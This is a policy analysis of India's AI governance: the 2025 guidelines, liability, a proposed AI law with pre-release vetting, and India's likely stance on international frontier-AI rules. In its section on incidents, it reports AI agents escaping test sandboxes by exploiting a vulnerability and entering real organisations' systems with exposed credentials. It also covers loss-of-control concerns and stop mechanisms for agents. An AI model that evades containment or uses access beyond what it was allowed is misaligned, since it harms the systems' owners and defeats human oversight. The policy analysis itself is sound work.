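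If the bank rejected her complaint, she would have to show that it had broken a law. The committee's table of AI harms and the statutes that cover them lists discrimination in hiring but not in lending. She might argue under consumer law that the bank provided a deficient service. Data protection law would help if the bank had used her data without consent, but a model can also produce wrong assessments from data people gave willingly.

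The RBI would be responsible for enforcement. It could also run an incident database for the financial sector, connected to the national one. The bank could report the error there without fear of a penalty. If other lenders reported similar errors, policymakers would learn that these models misjudge self-employed people and could set a standard for testing the models. This would help later applicants more than it helped her, since her complaint would be handled separately.

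Graded liability would divide responsibility between the bank and the vendor. A bank that never tested the model on self-employed applicants should bear more of it than one that did. The committee did not say how a court should set each share, who would have to prove carelessness, or whether the tailor would receive anything if both companies had been careful. It also noted the RBI committee's advice to take a "tolerant" view of "first time/one-off aberrations" in finance, though it added that the rule of law was paramount. The bank might therefore escape a penalty if this was its first such error.

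Even with these gaps, the scheme suits this harm fairly well, because the bank already has a regulator and its customer knows whom to complain to. It would work less well if a general-purpose model helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The police could pursue the criminal, and the hospital would have to report the attack to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, within six hours. But no sector regulator oversees companies that train general-purpose models.

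### Severe risks and frontier developers

MeitY's committee included severe risks among its six categories, which are malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic disruption, loss of control and threats to national security. The national security category covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. In a passage on foresight, the committee warned that advanced systems might create covert protocols for communicating with one another and cause "disruptive loss of control".

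To prevent loss of control, the guidelines recommended that humans be able to review or override AI outputs at critical decision points. For systems that act too fast for this, as in algorithmic trading, they suggested circuit breakers and automated checks. They also called for regular testing, audit trails and reporting, especially in critical sectors. One recommendation was to "require" human oversight and other safeguards, a firmer word than the guidelines used for most measures.

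These are sensible precautions for a system that controls a power grid. They would protect much less against a model that becomes dangerous while its developer is still testing it, or one that anyone can download and run without the safeguards. The committee treated loss of control mainly as a problem of how organisations use AI, in keeping with its general approach of regulating applications.

The guidelines contain no duties specific to frontier developers. The committee proposed no compute threshold, no notice to the government before large training runs and no mandatory pre-release testing. It did not discuss whether developers should be free to publish the weights of highly capable models, or how they should protect weights from theft. Its list of risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate systems, but the committee did not give it the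 right to demand access to a model from any developer, Indian or foreign.

The committee came closest to mentioning frontier developers in an annex, where it listed the G7's code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI as an example of a voluntary commitment. It did not recommend that Indian companies adopt the code. In another annex, it summarised the EU's AI Act as imposing strict requirements on high-risk applications and left out the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

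In the introduction to the guidelines, the committee noted that some experts expect AI to outperform humans at scientific research and other work within a decade, and asked what this would mean for governance. At the launch, Sood mentioned claims that artificial general intelligence was only two years away, as TelecomLive's *Govt committee lays down guidelines for AI governance in India* reported. The committee mostly recommended continued monitoring, through forecasting, simulation exercises and periodic reviews.

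The omission may reflect India's effort to create its own developers, though the committee did not give this as a reason. The government was supporting four start-ups to build Indian foundation models, covering up to 25 percent of their compute costs through grants and equity. Duties on training would have applied first to these start-ups.

### What the guidelines contain on international cooperation

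The committee devoted about half a page to "global diplomacy on AI governance". It began with national security and sovereignty, and cited the American and Chinese AI action plans as evidence that AI governance had become central to foreign policy. It concluded that India should make AI governance part of its foreign policy, keep participating in forums such as the G20, the UN and the OECD, and deliver "tangible outcomes" as host of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

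MeitY's committee then linked this to India's domestic approach, which it presented as a governance model for other countries. It wrote that India's "balanced approach" could benefit countries in the Global South, which have most of the world's population.

The guidelines were most specific about technical cooperation. They recommended that a committee of international experts develop global standards for checking whether content is genuine, and that the AI Safety Institute represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. India's standards body already contributes to international AI standards.

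The committee took no position on whether India should accept binding international rules on frontier models or any other aspect of AI. It did not discuss inspections, recognition of other countries' safety tests, or foreign laws that apply to Indian companies. It described the purpose of AI diplomacy only as furthering "India's interests", without defining them.

An Indian negotiator could reasonably infer from the guidelines that the government prefers voluntary measures and rules on applications, and would probably propose them first. The guidelines are much weaker evidence that India would refuse anything else. The committee's main reasons for avoiding a new law were that India's AI industry was young and that existing law covered many of the current risks. It limited both reasons to the present stage, and neither applies very directly to a rule that covers only the largest models.

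### The government's reasons and Sinha's criticism

When Krishnan introduced the guidelines, he described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", as quoted by Sinha. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) also reported that the government had consciously chosen to avoid prescriptive regulation. In his foreword, Krishnan wrote that a few global players controlled most of the world's computing power, data and models, and that India wanted to widen access to them.

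The committee added that AI could raise productivity and create jobs, that burdensome rules could hold back a young industry, and that Indian regulators had limited capacity. The capacity argument is weaker than it looks, because the committee's own scheme depends on regulators being able to find out, for example, why a bank's model refused a loan. A regulator short of experts would struggle to do that as well as to license AI models.

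Sinha thought the guidelines were "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. He wrote that the committee blamed a lack of predictable and timely enforcement of existing laws, but did little more than tell regulators to be vigilant. It proposed graded liability while warning against stifling innovation. He noted that the committee was specific only about deepfakes and gave "a wide berth" to more controversial uses, such as facial recognition in public services. He also connected the timing to the February summit, where the government would want a framework to present.

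Sinha is a little too harsh, since the committee did propose complaints channels, audits, an incident database and criteria for dividing liability. But he is right about the central weakness, because the guidelines attach no penalty to any of these measures, and the tailor in Nagpur could not rely on the guidelines in court.

The government defended the guidelines in December 2025, though it did not mention Sinha. In a release from its press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), it stated that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sector regulators remained responsible for enforcement. This fairly answers the concern that the guidelines suspended existing law, but it doesn't answer Sinha's point, since guidelines without legal force cannot forbid a deployment that the law permits. The committee had also left the classification of risks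 for later, so nobody could yet say which systems counted as high-risk.

The Internet Governance Project had given a better argument for restraint on liability during the consultation. It expected AI companies and their business customers to settle many liability questions by contract, without a uniform law, and thought that obligations should depend on how AI is used. A bank and its vendor could agree on who pays for a faulty model, but the tailor who lost the loan is not a party to their contract.

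### What existed a year later

The committee divided its action plan into short-, medium- and long-term tasks but gave no dates. The only time frame in its discussion of accountability was nine to twelve months, for a compliance schedule that MeitY "may" publish. In the short term, the committee wanted the government to set up the governance group and the expert committee, develop a risk framework, clarify liability and prepare for the incident database. The database would start operating in the medium term.

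The institutions were slow to form. On 15 February 2026, just before the summit, an official explainer from the Press Information Bureau (2026) still described all three as bodies the guidelines recommended establishing. This was odd for the AI Safety Institute, which the committee had called "recently established" three months earlier. But the committee had also asked the government to give the institute adequate resources and a dedicated secretariat, so it was probably far from complete when the guidelines came out, and the explainer suggests that officials still regarded it as unfinished in February.

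MeitY set up the governance group on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* called it India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across government. The April announcement described the expert committee's support for the group as still to come.

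The group's membership, listed in Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy*, differs from the committee's proposal. The committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, but Vaishnaw chairs the group himself. This gives the group more political weight, but it also means that the minister responsible for promoting AI leads the body that oversees AI. The members include the Chief Economic Adviser and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, but not the sector regulators that the committee wanted to include.

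The foreign and home ministries are also missing from the list, although the committee had proposed both. The foreign ministry's absence matters for international rules because the group's terms of reference include developing India's "position and strategy on AI governance". The guidelines made the foreign ministry responsible for AI diplomacy, so the two will have to work together.

The group also received economic tasks that the committee had not proposed. It must assess how AI will affect jobs, and it must sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" based on the available data, skills and legal frameworks, and on how well the workforce can adjust. The group could therefore urge caution on economic grounds, for example by recommending a delay to a safe system because too many workers would lose their jobs at once.

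By July 2026 the government had still not settled the liability question of whether AI services were intermediaries. The committee had wanted the IT Act amended to make this clear. MeitY moved much faster on deepfakes, bringing binding rules on synthetic content into force within four months of the guidelines. The committee had put new laws for emerging risks in the long-term part of its plan, but Vaishnaw called for an AI law in October 2026, less than a year after MeitY published the plan.

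## The proposed AI law and the testing of models before release

In December 2025, a month after MeitY released the 2025 guidelines, Krishnan said the government was not planning a dedicated AI law, Hindustan Times reported. By October 2026, his minister, Vaishnaw, wanted one. MeitY has not yet published a bill or the consultation paper that should precede it, so what is known about the proposed law comes mainly from two speeches by Vaishnaw and from anonymous officials. Some of these officials described a requirement to test powerful models before release, which could restore some of the control that MeitY gave up in March 2024.

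### Vaishnaw's two announcements

Vaishnaw made his first announcement on 8 October 2026 in New Delhi, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI. "Time has come for AI regulation," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. He promised the consultation paper within a month, covering safety, "humanity", skills, inclusion and harm, but did not clearly promise a statute. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* quotes him arguing that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law" and that industry would have to do most of the work. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports that he also said the government had already decided how to regulate AI, which makes the purpose of the consultation less clear.

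The announcement contrasted with the World Bank's report, which advised poorer countries to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws. Krishnan acknowledged at the report's launch that India had earlier proposed much the same. But he said that times had changed since the Bank wrote the report, and that "the existential risks are laid out far more explicitly" now. MeitY's committee had not focused the 2025 guidelines on threats to humanity's survival.

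On 23 October, at a conference hosted by NDTV, Vaishnaw went further and called for a law, saying AI's risks had passed a "threshold". Hindustan Times noted that he gave no date for a bill and no details of its scope, the regulator or the penalties. He still said the government's bias was "towards innovation", and criticised what he saw as a European habit of stifling new technologies early. The newspaper inferred that he had in mind a law aimed at harms, not a licensing regime. He was more specific about control, saying that agents and models had to remain in human hands, with "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". He also wanted the rules to be "globally aligned", and compared AI to the nuclear industry.

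The government's position has changed, but less than the contrast with Krishnan's statement suggests. The 2025 guidelines ruled out a separate law only for the time being, and Vaishnaw now says the risks have changed.

### The incidents in which agents reached real systems

For much of 2026, the government treated AI-enabled hacking as a problem for the people who defend computer systems. The cybersecurity agency CERT-In warned about frontier AI in April. On 30 July, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the Lok Sabha that AI could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. As ANI reported in *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), he cited automated detection of malicious domains, a training certificate for security professionals, and exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. None of these measures put a duty on the companies that develop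 AI models.

Those companies were having trouble containing their own models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. In September, OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* lists these cases as precedents for what happened in India.

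CERT-In described the Indian incidents on 15 October, in a notice rated "critical" on its *Advisories* page. Several AI providers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The models read business records, including personal data. They got in with passwords and keys that the organisations had left exposed in public code or configuration files, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. None of the organisations noticed. CERT-In did not name the organisations or the providers.

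This advisory is the primary source for the incidents. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) called it India's first official account of such incidents. The foreign coverage relied on CERT-In, so it does not independently confirm the details.

The incidents exposed a gap in Indian law. The six-hour deadline for reporting incidents to CERT-In does not help if the victims never notice an attack. The government found out only because the AI companies chose to tell it. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that CERT-In recommended that developers promptly notify it and the victims whenever an agent interacts with a real system. A law could make this notification mandatory.

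CERT-In published the advisory a week after Vaishnaw's first announcement, so its publication cannot have prompted him to act. But CERT-In is part of MeitY and had received the disclosures earlier, so ministers may well have known about them. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* attributes the rethink to convincing deepfakes, anxiety about agents and the cybersecurity risks they pose. The agents probably mattered more, since MeitY had already dealt with deepfakes in its February amendments to the IT Rules without proposing a new law.

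### The American restrictions of June 2026

Accounts of India's thinking also mention an event in the United States. NDTV reports that the US restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June on national security grounds, and that it later lifted the restrictions and access began to return in July. NDTV does not identify the agency or order involved. TelecomLive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion*, which was online by June, mentions "recent restrictions" on access to advanced AI systems. This fits NDTV's account but does not confirm which models the US restricted or why.

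It is also less certain that the restrictions contributed to the proposed law. NDTV calls them a "possible reference point" for India, but the officials it quotes mention the United States only to explain that India could not do the same, because the Indian executive cannot impose such restrictions without legislation.

Officials who spoke to TelecomLive about the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to build up domestic AI, drew a different lesson, that critical AI infrastructure and data should remain available to Indian users whatever happened in geopolitics. Krishnan also warned on 8 October that proprietary models could carry Indian data abroad, and called for "strategic autonomy". A government that fears losing access to foreign models has reason to build its own, and perhaps to be careful about delaying the foreign ones. The restrictions are therefore not a clear argument for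 vetting.

### The options that officials described

The fullest account of what the law might contain comes from unnamed officials who spoke to NDTV while MeitY was preparing the consultation paper. They described options for discussion, and none said the government had adopted any of them.

The first problem is to define a frontier model. A compute threshold is easy to apply, because a developer knows roughly how many FLOP it will use before it starts training. But some models below the threshold may be dangerous, and some above it may pose little risk. A definition based on capability follows the risk more closely, but no one can know whether it covers a model until someone tests that model. The government could combine the two by using compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what safeguards they need.

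A foreign developer might want to offer Indian customers a model that is very good at finding flaws in banking software. Under the sandbox option, it would first have to test the model in an isolated environment, for example to see whether the model could break into a copy of a payment system. Officials also mentioned "a vetting process before it rolls out", in which the developer might have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

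The government could then let the developer release the model with limits, and one official idea was to restrict particular functions or users. For example, the developer might offer the flaw-finding function only to banks' security teams and give everyone else a version that refused such requests. This would preserve much of the model's value for defence, but the restriction would work only if the developer could tell a bank's employee from a criminal with a stolen account.

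If the developer sold the model as an agent that repaired flaws by itself, the developer might also have to require human approval for sensitive actions and provide a way to stop the agent. The Indian Express reported that CERT-In has already advised developers to end an agent's run automatically if the agent reaches a third party's system or uses credentials without authorisation, and to let an independent human operator stop or restart it. This option has the most support on the record, because Vaishnaw asked for something similar on 23 October.

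Vetting before release would not have prevented the Indian incidents, because the agents were still being researched and evaluated when they reached live systems. Sandboxes can fail. Anthropic's test environments mistakenly allowed internet access, NDTV noted, and OpenAI's models exploited a vulnerability to get online. Agents from both companies also took unauthorised actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so an Indian testing laboratory would need strong containment. To prevent a repeat, the law would have to regulate how developers run their tests, for example by requiring them to block network access by default, as CERT-In recommended.

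Vetting would also do little about the criminals whom CERT-In found attacking Indian organisations for money, because they used open-source agent tools that anyone can download. These tools cut the time between break-in and damage from days to a few hours. The case for vetting is stronger for future models whose capabilities are not yet widely available, particularly open-weight ones.

### How vetting would differ from the March advisory

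The clearest difference is the legal basis. MeitY never named a provision that allowed it to demand permission in 2024. Officials now say that "there have to be legislative provisions for India to enact", much as the ministry's critics did at the time. An Act of Parliament could also put duties directly on developers, whether or not they are intermediaries with safe harbour to lose.

The scope would probably also be much narrower. The March advisory covered any untested model or algorithm on any platform, whereas the vetting option covers only the most capable models. The Bengaluru company with the crop-advice chatbot would have needed permission in 2024 but would probably not need vetting under this option. That depends on how "most capable" is defined, and officials acknowledged that a broad definition could cover start-ups and researchers whose systems pose far less risk.

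Officials have said less about the criteria for the tests. The March advisory made reliability the criterion but set no standard for judging it. Vetting would assess whether a model could cause significant harm and whether its safeguards were good enough, which is more useful for frontier models. But officials have not said which harms the tests would cover or what result would count as a pass. Before MeitY could tell any company what to do, it would have to decide, for instance, how much help a model could give an amateur hacker before its developer had to withhold it.

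It is also unclear who would decide, as it was in 2024. "Vetting" could mean that developers test their own models and file the results, that a government institute runs the tests, or that an official must approve each release. Only mandatory approval would be a licence of the kind MeitY demanded in 2024. Vaishnaw's remark that industry must do most of the work suggests something closer to developers testing their own models.

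A government institute may not be ready to run the tests. Officials later told NDTV that the government was "considering" an AI safety institute, although a year earlier MeitY's committee had described one as recently established.

### Conflicting reports in November

By early November some officials sounded much less interested in a general law. One MeitY official, speaking anonymously, told Hindustan Times that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone" and that sector regulators should go ahead with their own rules, as the Reserve Bank and the securities regulator already had.

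An NDTV Profit report, online by 16 November, gave almost the opposite impression. Its unnamed sources said a draft AI law was in its final stages and the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. They expected a 60-day consultation and said the government was considering legislation in the Budget Session of Parliament, which usually runs from late January to early April.

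By 24 November, officials had told NDTV that the government wanted to avoid "an entirely new regulatory architecture". They said the government's aims were to support AI development, fill gaps in existing laws, decide who is liable for harm, and set testing standards. The consultation paper was still being vetted internally. Other ministries and then the public would comment on it before the government started drafting legislation.

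Some of these differences are easy to reconcile. A government could leave banks' use of AI to the Reserve Bank and still require tests of the few most powerful models, because no sector regulator is responsible for those. Both the tougher and the milder accounts include testing standards. MeitY could put a short chapter on frontier models into an amended IT Act, creating new duties without a whole new system.

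The accounts of the timetable are harder to reconcile, since a law cannot be in its final stages if officials have not begun to draft it. On 25 November Krishnan told reporters that the AI regulation papers were "in the final stages", according to Asianet Newsable. NDTV Profit's sources may have been talking about the same papers, or MeitY may have a working text that other officials do not count as a draft. Krishnan's statement deserves more weight because he made it under his own name, and it concerned only the papers.

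Indian experts also disagree about the form of the law. N.S. Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that the intermediary rules were a stopgap and that India needed "a robust AI law soon", covering anyone who uses AI. Kazim Rizvi, head of the think tank The Dialogue, thought the government was right to take its time while sector regulators responded to the risks they saw. He cited the securities regulator, which has told investment advisers to disclose their use of AI to clients and holds them responsible for the resulting decisions. His example works well for a known use of AI in a regulated profession, but it offers little guidance on a model that escapes its developer's test environment, where Nappinai's argument is stronger.

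The table separates what ministers and senior officials have said publicly from what unnamed officials have told reporters.

| Question | On the record | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be an AI law? | Yes (Vaishnaw, 23 October) | "Overarching legislation", or mainly existing laws with the gaps filled; both from NDTV's reports |
| Separate rules for frontier models? | No commitment | Under consideration (NDTV, NDTV Profit) |
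| Vetting before release? | No commitment | An option for discussion (NDTV) |
| A way to stop agents? | Yes, in some form (Vaishnaw, 23 October) | Under consideration (NDTV) |
| Who does most of the work? | Industry (Vaishnaw, 8 October) | Sector regulators should go ahead (Hindustan Times) |
| When will Parliament get a bill? | No date | Possibly the Budget Session (NDTV Profit) |

All the evidence that India may require pre-release vetting, the option most relevant to international rules on frontier AI, therefore comes from anonymous sources. Their accounts show that people in the government are considering such a rule, but Vaishnaw could drop it without contradicting anything he has said in public.

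### The delay to the consultation paper

MeitY missed Vaishnaw's early November deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry cited those developments as the reason, and placed the delay in the context of global concerns over AI and encryption.

Those concerns had become public only days earlier. On 2 December the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then said that the weaknesses, which they had found during testing, posed no immediate threat to the public. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*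 that the companies were restricting access to the research and withholding details of their methods.

India has a lot to lose if attackers can break widely used encryption. The Daily Jagran's *India Moves To Protect Aadhaar And UPI As US NSA Raises Alarm*, citing BusinessLine, reported that an unnamed official promised "special attention" to Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and UPI, the instant payment system.

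The encryption discoveries may be among the developments MeitY had in mind, and they would be a sensible reason to reconsider a paper on frontier models. But they cannot explain the whole delay, because the paper was already more than three weeks late when the American agency made its statement. Officials had also said in late November that other ministries still had to see it. The earlier weeks of delay could be due to slow drafting, or to disagreement between those who want a general law and those who prefer sector rules.

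As of 6 December 2026, MeitY had not published the paper. If it does so in January and allows 60 days for comments, the consultation will end in March, leaving only a few weeks to finish a bill before the Budget Session normally closes.

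## The view that restraint at home means resistance abroad

A government that will not burden its own AI developers has little reason to accept a treaty that would. MeitY's committee argued in 2025 that burdensome rules could hold back a young industry and that Indian regulators had limited capacity. Both arguments apply equally to treaty obligations, which India would find harder to undo than its own rules. The government could also have adopted strict rules for frontier models without waiting for other countries, but it didn't, presumably because it thought they would do India more harm than good.

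People who write about Indian AI policy tend to imply this view rather than argue for it. Nachiappan came close to arguing for it in 2024, when he described India's approach as "domestically grounded". He attributed the approach to market conditions at home and the preferences of Indian AI firms rather than to ideas of AI governance from the Global North. He did not discuss treaties, but anyone who accepts his description would expect Indian negotiators to be wary of a frontier AI rule drafted mostly in Washington and Brussels.

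Statements by ministers and senior officials are better evidence, although they concern domestic policy. In September 2025 Vaishnaw said that when regulation and innovation conflict, "we tend to tilt more towards innovation" (Business Standard's *India adopts techno legal route for AI safety, innovation, says Vaishnaw*). Four months later Krishnan said that innovation must take "the front seat" (Telegraph India's *India takes middle-path on AI regulation as innovation focus guides measured approach*, 2026).

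### What a negotiator can get approved at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam explained how politics at home can limit what a country agrees to abroad. He compared a negotiator to someone playing at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, while ministries, legislators, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. A deal has to be acceptable at both. "Win-set" is Putnam's term for all the agreements that would win approval at home.

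Putnam used "ratification" for any decision, formal or informal, that a country needs to endorse a deal or carry it out. By this definition, ratification fails if a government agrees on an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund but the trade unions refuse to cooperate. An AI treaty could fail the same way in India if MeitY never wrote the rules to implement it.

Two countries can agree only if their win-sets, the agreements each could get approved at home, overlap, so agreement is more likely when they are large. On this view, India has a small win-set on frontier rules because the people who kept domestic regulation light would also judge a treaty. The industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed in 2024 would be hard to persuade, since none of them supported a standalone AI law.

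However, the two groups would not be identical. Mohanty and Sahu expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have a lot of influence over AI policy, and both offices would probably have even more over a treaty. They also cited a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council who wanted "proactive regulatory intervention". Security officials might care less than MeitY about the costs to start-ups and more about what a foreign model could do to the power grid.

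Putnam's account also points to a weakness in the view. People at the domestic table compare a proposed treaty with no agreement, not with their ideal policy. The 2025 guidelines show which domestic policy the government preferred when it had a free choice. Its win-set would include every treaty it preferred to no agreement, which could be a much wider range. A ministry that favours voluntary codes might accept mandatory testing if the alternative was losing access to the best foreign models. It might also refuse to restrict Indian companies alone but agree to do so if other countries restricted theirs.

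The size of the win-set therefore depends partly on how much having no deal would hurt. Putnam expected support for international agreements to be stronger in small, dependent countries than in self-sufficient ones like the United States. India is hard to place on this scale because it has a huge domestic market but relies on foreign companies for the most capable models.

Disagreement inside the government could let it accept more kinds of treaty than it could if it were united. Suppose 45 percent of the people whose approval counts want a treaty on reporting AI incidents and would rather have no agreement than a licensing treaty. Another 45 percent want licensing and would rather have no agreement than a reporting treaty, which they think would let governments pretend they had solved the problem. The last 10 percent prefer licensing but would accept either. Each treaty then beats no agreement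 by 55 to 45. If instead 90 percent wanted reporting and rejected licensing, only the reporting treaty could pass. This example applies Putnam's arithmetic to AI. Mohanty and Sahu found that India's government was divided, but nobody knows how large the factions are.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can credibly ask for concessions by pointing to opposition at home. Putnam cites the Panama Canal talks, in which American negotiators warned several times that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. An Indian negotiator could likewise use the founders' hostility to licensing to ask for guaranteed access to foreign models or help with testing. India's vocal restraint at home might then be the start of a negotiation rather than a refusal. The tactic fails if India asks for more than the other side can give.

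Putnam called the two tables a metaphor rather than a theory, and Milne (2011) used archival research to challenge his account in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*. The metaphor helps identify who could block a treaty, but it does not show how likely they are to do so.

### Three proposals under two sets of rules

Nobody has put the exact proposals in the following example to India, and the judgments about what would pass are estimates. Each proposal is judged first under the 2025 guidelines and then under a law with pre-release testing, one of the options officials have described.

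Voluntary commitments would be the easiest to accept. Frontier developers would promise, with governments' encouragement, to publish their safety policies and test results. Under the 2025 guidelines, India could agree almost immediately, because MeitY's committee preferred voluntary measures and no Indian company would have to change anything. India would probably also agree if it had a testing law, but its developers might be less enthusiastic because they would have a legal duty at home, while rivals that did not sell in India would only have made a promise.

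Mandatory incident reporting would be harder for India to accept. Each country would require developers to tell a national authority whenever one of their models got into someone else's systems without permission, and the authorities would share these reports. The committee wanted a confidential incident database without penalties, so a duty to report would go further than the 2025 guidelines. But India already makes organisations report cyberattacks to CERT-In, and its telecom regulator wants telecom companies to report serious AI failures. Only the duty on developers and the sharing of reports abroad would be new. India could probably accept both if CERT-In received the reports and decided what to share.

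Incident reporting might become an easy treaty commitment for India under a new law. Officials told NDTV that the framework could include such reporting, in which case the treaty would mostly commit India to something it was already doing.

The hardest proposal is an international licence, which would require developers to get an international body's approval before releasing any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Under the 2025 guidelines, India would almost certainly refuse. The committee advised against mandatory approvals unless they were necessary, and founders had objected strongly to a much vaguer permission requirement in 2024. India would also have little say over the tests. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that the country had not produced a single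 AI safety benchmark.

A domestic law requiring pre-release testing would remove some of these objections, because the government would have accepted that certain models need testing before release, and Indian companies would already be paying for the tests. The remaining objection would be about who decides. India might accept a treaty under which each country licensed its own developers' models to a common standard, but still reject one that let a foreign body veto an Indian model.

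Changing the domestic rules therefore makes a great deal of difference to the licence but little to voluntary commitments. The view that restraint at home means resistance abroad is most convincing for the strictest proposals, but even for those it would be much less convincing if Parliament passed a testing law.

### Why a treaty duty would need an Act of Parliament

Officials say that the Indian executive cannot restrict AI models without legislation. It would also need legislation to impose a restriction required by a treaty, for reasons a Supreme Court judge set out in *Maganbhai v. Union of India* (1969, available on Indian Kanoon). India and Pakistan had asked a tribunal to settle their border in the Rann of Kutch, and the tribunal gave Pakistan about 350 of the 3,500 square miles it claimed. Petitioners argued that the government could not carry out the award without amending the Constitution.

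The judge disagreed, because the award settled a disputed border and did not give away Indian territory. He explained that the executive can enter into treaties on its own, and that these bind India in international law but do not by themselves bind people in India. The government needs legislation if a treaty restricts the rights of "citizens or others" or changes the law.

The government could therefore sign voluntary commitments on AI without going to Parliament, but it would need a law to make private developers report incidents or apply for a licence, because either duty would restrict what they may lawfully do.

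Article 253 of the Constitution lets Parliament legislate on any subject, for the whole country, to implement a treaty. This includes subjects it normally has to leave to the state legislatures, such as the police and public health. The article, *Legislation for giving effect to international agreements*, also covers "any decision made at any international conference, association or other body", a phrase that was not in the 1948 draft. This phrase means that Parliament could give legal force to a decision made at an AI summit even if the countries there had not signed a treaty.

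GKToday's *Article 253* lists the Environment (Protection) Act among the laws that Parliament has passed with this power. The power may matter less for AI, because Parliament passed the IT Act without needing a treaty to justify it. Article 253 would mainly prevent disputes about whether an AI law covered subjects that belong to the states. It also doesn't require Parliament to act, so India could sign a treaty and never pass the law to implement it.

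The judge in *Maganbhai* quoted a 1937 British ruling in which the court noted that a parliament may refuse to perform a treaty and leave the state in default. Putnam called this "involuntary defection" because the negotiator meant to keep the promise but could not get it approved at home. Refusal is unlikely in India because a government needs the confidence of the Lok Sabha to stay in office. Delay is more likely, as with the Digital India Act.

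Indian courts sometimes apply treaties without waiting for Parliament, a practice that the University of Minnesota's *India and Treaties* dates to the years after 1978. In 1997, the Supreme Court used the UN convention on discrimination against women to write guidelines on workplace harassment, according to GKToday. A court could perhaps use an AI treaty to decide how careful a developer should have been, but it is hard to imagine one setting up a licensing system.

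The legal position gives the view some support. Because India has no AI law, the government would have to persuade Parliament to write any binding treaty duty into domestic law from scratch. If India already had a law requiring pre-release testing, the government might only need to amend it.

### The promotion of India's approach as a global model

The government presents its light-touch regulation as a model for other countries, not as a temporary compromise. Vaishnaw told Forbes India that the world saw India as a potential leader in developing a techno-legal model, "in contrast to the purely legal approach followed in some geographies". He expected technology that detects deepfakes or bias to make AI safer than law alone could. He promoted the same idea at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Tech-Legal AI Framework* (2026).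 In July a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, offered India's "AI for All" philosophy to a UN meeting as a model that would not stifle innovation, according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026).

The Principal Scientific Adviser's office also published a white paper on the techno-legal approach. *India's Techno-Legal Vision For AI Governance* (Jain, 2026) quotes an executive at the Judge Group, a staffing and consulting firm, who summed up India's pitch as "practical compliance without freezing innovation".

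Indian officials usually contrast their approach with Europe's. Vaishnaw said in September 2025 that many countries wanted to pass a law and believed "that safety will follow", according to The New Indian Express' *India adopts techno-legal path for AI safety*. He said India would let technology develop first and then build the right regulation. Krishnan complained in January 2026 that the EU had legislated "even before AI had started". In his October speech calling for an Indian AI law, Vaishnaw described the European approach as an attempt to "swat" every innovation early, Hindustan Times reported.

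Accepting a treaty modelled on the EU's AI Act would now embarrass India. But India wants other countries to copy its approach, so it is not trying to avoid international rules altogether, and a techno-legal rule can be binding. For instance, a treaty could require developers to build a way for humans to stop any AI agent, a safeguard Vaishnaw has asked for.

The criticism of Europe is also mostly about timing. Vaishnaw and Krishnan objected to laws that come too early, an objection that weakens as the technology matures. Krishnan later pointed out that even the United States, once the "loudest voice against AI regulation", was restricting access to some frontier models. He said India had exchanged notes on regulation with the EU and with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative (The Free Press Journal's *India Developing Balanced AI Regulatory Framework To Protect Users Without Hindering Innovation*).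 Sudeep Shrivastava, who runs the IndiaAI Mission's operations, went further on 7 October 2026, saying that AI safety badly needed proper regulation and that India and other countries should help write it instead of leaving it to the United States and China, Ayush reported. A government that simply opposed frontier rules would be unlikely to ask to help write them.

### The objection that India changes its mind too often

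The view assumes that India's domestic choices reveal a stable preference, but its critics can point to a record that looks unstable. MeitY dropped its demand for permission after two weeks in March 2024. The government later issued guidelines that advised against a separate AI law, then announced eleven months later that it was time for regulation. As Sinha noted, the timing of the guidelines also suited the summit that India hosted three months after issuing them.

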